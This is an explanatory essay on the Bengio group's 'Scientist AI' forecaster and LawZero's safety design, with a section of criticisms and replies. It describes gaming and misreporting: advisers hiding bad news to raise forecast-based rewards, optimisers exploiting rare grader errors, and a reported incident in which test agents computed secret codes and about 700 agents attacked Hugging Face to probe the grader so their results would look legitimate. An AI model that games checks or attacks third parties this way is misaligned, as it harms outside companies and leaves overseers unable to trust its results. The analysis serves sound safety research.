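Suppose Scientist AI replaces the bakery's accountant. The adviser proposes a plan, Scientist AI gives an honest estimate of the year's profit, and the adviser receives that amount as a reward. The adviser still earns a high reward for the plan that postpones all maintenance to month thirteen, because an honest forecast of that year's profit is high.

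An adviser can still gain by leaving out bad news, such as the roadworks that cut the oven's benefit from £5,000 to £2,000, because even an honest forecaster can't supply a fact that only the adviser has. The forecaster treats the proposal as written by an interested party, so it may allow for omissions. If a quarter of such proposals hide a problem of this size, its honest forecast is 0.75 × 5,000 + 0.25 × 2,000 = £4,250. The adviser then gains £2,250 by not mentioning the roadworks, and an adviser with nothing to hide gets £750 less than its plan is worth.

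The forecaster's remaining errors also matter more when an agent trains against it. Bengio and colleagues show that, if training converges as they assume, confident mistakes become rare among the questions people ask after deployment. Suppose the forecaster badly overrates one plan in a million. An owner who asks about 20 ordinary plans has a 0.002% chance of asking about an overrated one. An agent that tries a million different plans during training has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and training will then reinforce that plan. A guarantee about typical questions therefore gives little assurance about questions that an optimiser has selected. The same problem arises with any grader an agent trains against.

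The guardrail comes under the same pressure if somebody trains an agent to earn forecast-based rewards subject to it, because the agent gets a signal about which plans pass and can exploit an imperfect definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues remark that defining harm well enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI. They don't need such a definition, because their design uses the definition only to decide what the guardrail blocks and to analyse the system, never to train anything.

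Someone also still has to choose which world the forecast describes. Suppose the oven brings in £5,000, plus another £800 if the bank sees the forecast and offers a cheaper loan. The plan would earn £5,000 if nobody saw the forecast and £5,800 if the bank did, and either is an honest answer. The first removes the adviser's reason to write a plan that works by advertising its own forecast, and the second measures what the owner will really get. The forecaster can't choose between them because it has no stake in the bakery, so the designers have to, just as they choose the scaffold's criteria for the bank. This is better than a forecaster silently making such choices to raise its own score, because other people can read the criteria and object. But whoever writes the criteria controls which of several possible futures a widely read forecast brings about.

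LawZero acknowledges part of this, saying that its training produces neither a sycophant nor a schemer, but not a saint either. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, place the forecaster inside a larger system in which a scaffold proposes actions, the forecaster estimates their consequences, and other controls limit the agent's permissions. These controls include independent checks, human approval and a silent monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel.

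One of the incidents they describe shows why a neutral scorer isn't enough. In 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test were supposed to obtain secret codes by breaking into software, but they found a way to calculate the codes instead. They believed an automated grader would inspect their activity records and reject codes obtained this way. About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the grader worked and make their results look legitimate. The grader actually checked only whether the codes were correct. It had no goals and nobody had fooled it, but the agents still had a reason to find out what it would accept.

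So Scientist AI would remove the forecaster's own gain from forecasts that come true, and it should weaken the adviser's gain from a persuasive pitch. The adviser would still gain from arranging events to suit the forecast. Removing that gain requires limits on the agent, such as short steps or rewards that leave out certain effects.

### Criticisms and replies

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticises an earlier result from Bengio's programme that bounds the chance of harm from an action. The bound holds only if the system considers the true theory of the world and initially gives it a probability above zero. Otherwise the result provides no bound, not even a weaker one. Checking this condition for a system that works in every domain would mean checking that its model of the world is adequate, which is much of what the guarantee was supposed to provide.

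The newer paper keeps a version of this condition for its claims about accuracy. Bengio and colleagues defend it by pointing out that their causal models can express every known scientific theory, because they can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. Their safety bound avoids the condition by measuring danger against P_n instead of the truth. That answers the criticism formally, but, as already mentioned, the bound then covers only the dangers that P_n predicts.

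The critique also argues that the forecaster lacks goals only until someone adds code that gives it some, and that no theorem about training can rule that out. Bengio and colleagues don't dispute this, and say their guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the forecaster as part of an agent. They want any such agency to be in code that people can inspect. Whether people put it there depends on rules and institutions, and companies have strong commercial reasons to build agents.

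Another criticism in the same critique is that a system can't learn causes without acting. This is too strong in general, because a dataset can include randomised trials and other past experiments. The criticism has more force for the question the design depends on most, which is what would happen if this forecaster published q, because old records contain no examples of that. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up toy situations in which forecasts influence outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. They assume that the mechanisms that produced past data will also operate in the future. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating these questions accurately an open problem. If the forecaster misjudges how drivers react to a forecast, the scaffold will publish the wrong fixed point, and nobody can check the answers for forecasts it never published.

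Bengio's group also responds to the worry that a hidden optimiser could form inside the network and distort a few crucial answers while giving sensible explanations. The forecaster has to express its reasoning as statements in ordinary language and assign a probability to each, so a false conclusion should conflict with some of its other answers and raise the loss. They accept that this check might miss beliefs the network can't put into words, and for those they rely on the claim that coordinated errors are rare.

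### What exists so far

The 2026 paper contains proofs and informal arguments but no experiments. It specifies what converting text into claims and facts must achieve but gives no algorithm for doing it. The forecaster is also supposed to start from random weights, because existing language models have already learned to imitate people, so LawZero can't adapt one.

Money has been less of an obstacle since September 2026, when Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars for the project. At the time, LawZero (2026) described Scientist AI as still in development and expected its uses to include guardrails for today's leading models. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, also describes a system that researchers are still building.

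Some of the assumptions could be tested before the whole system exists. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on the new kind of data and comparing its safety and reasoning with those of ordinary models. They also propose pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask what is true or what somebody said, to test whether a model distinguishes the two on subjects where its training data are mostly claims. Another test would check whether the gradients of forecasters with similar losses predict which ones make dangerous errors. If they do, training could concentrate on dangerous forecasters without any signal from consequences, and C_bad would be large. None of these tests involves an agent that earns its reward from the forecasts.
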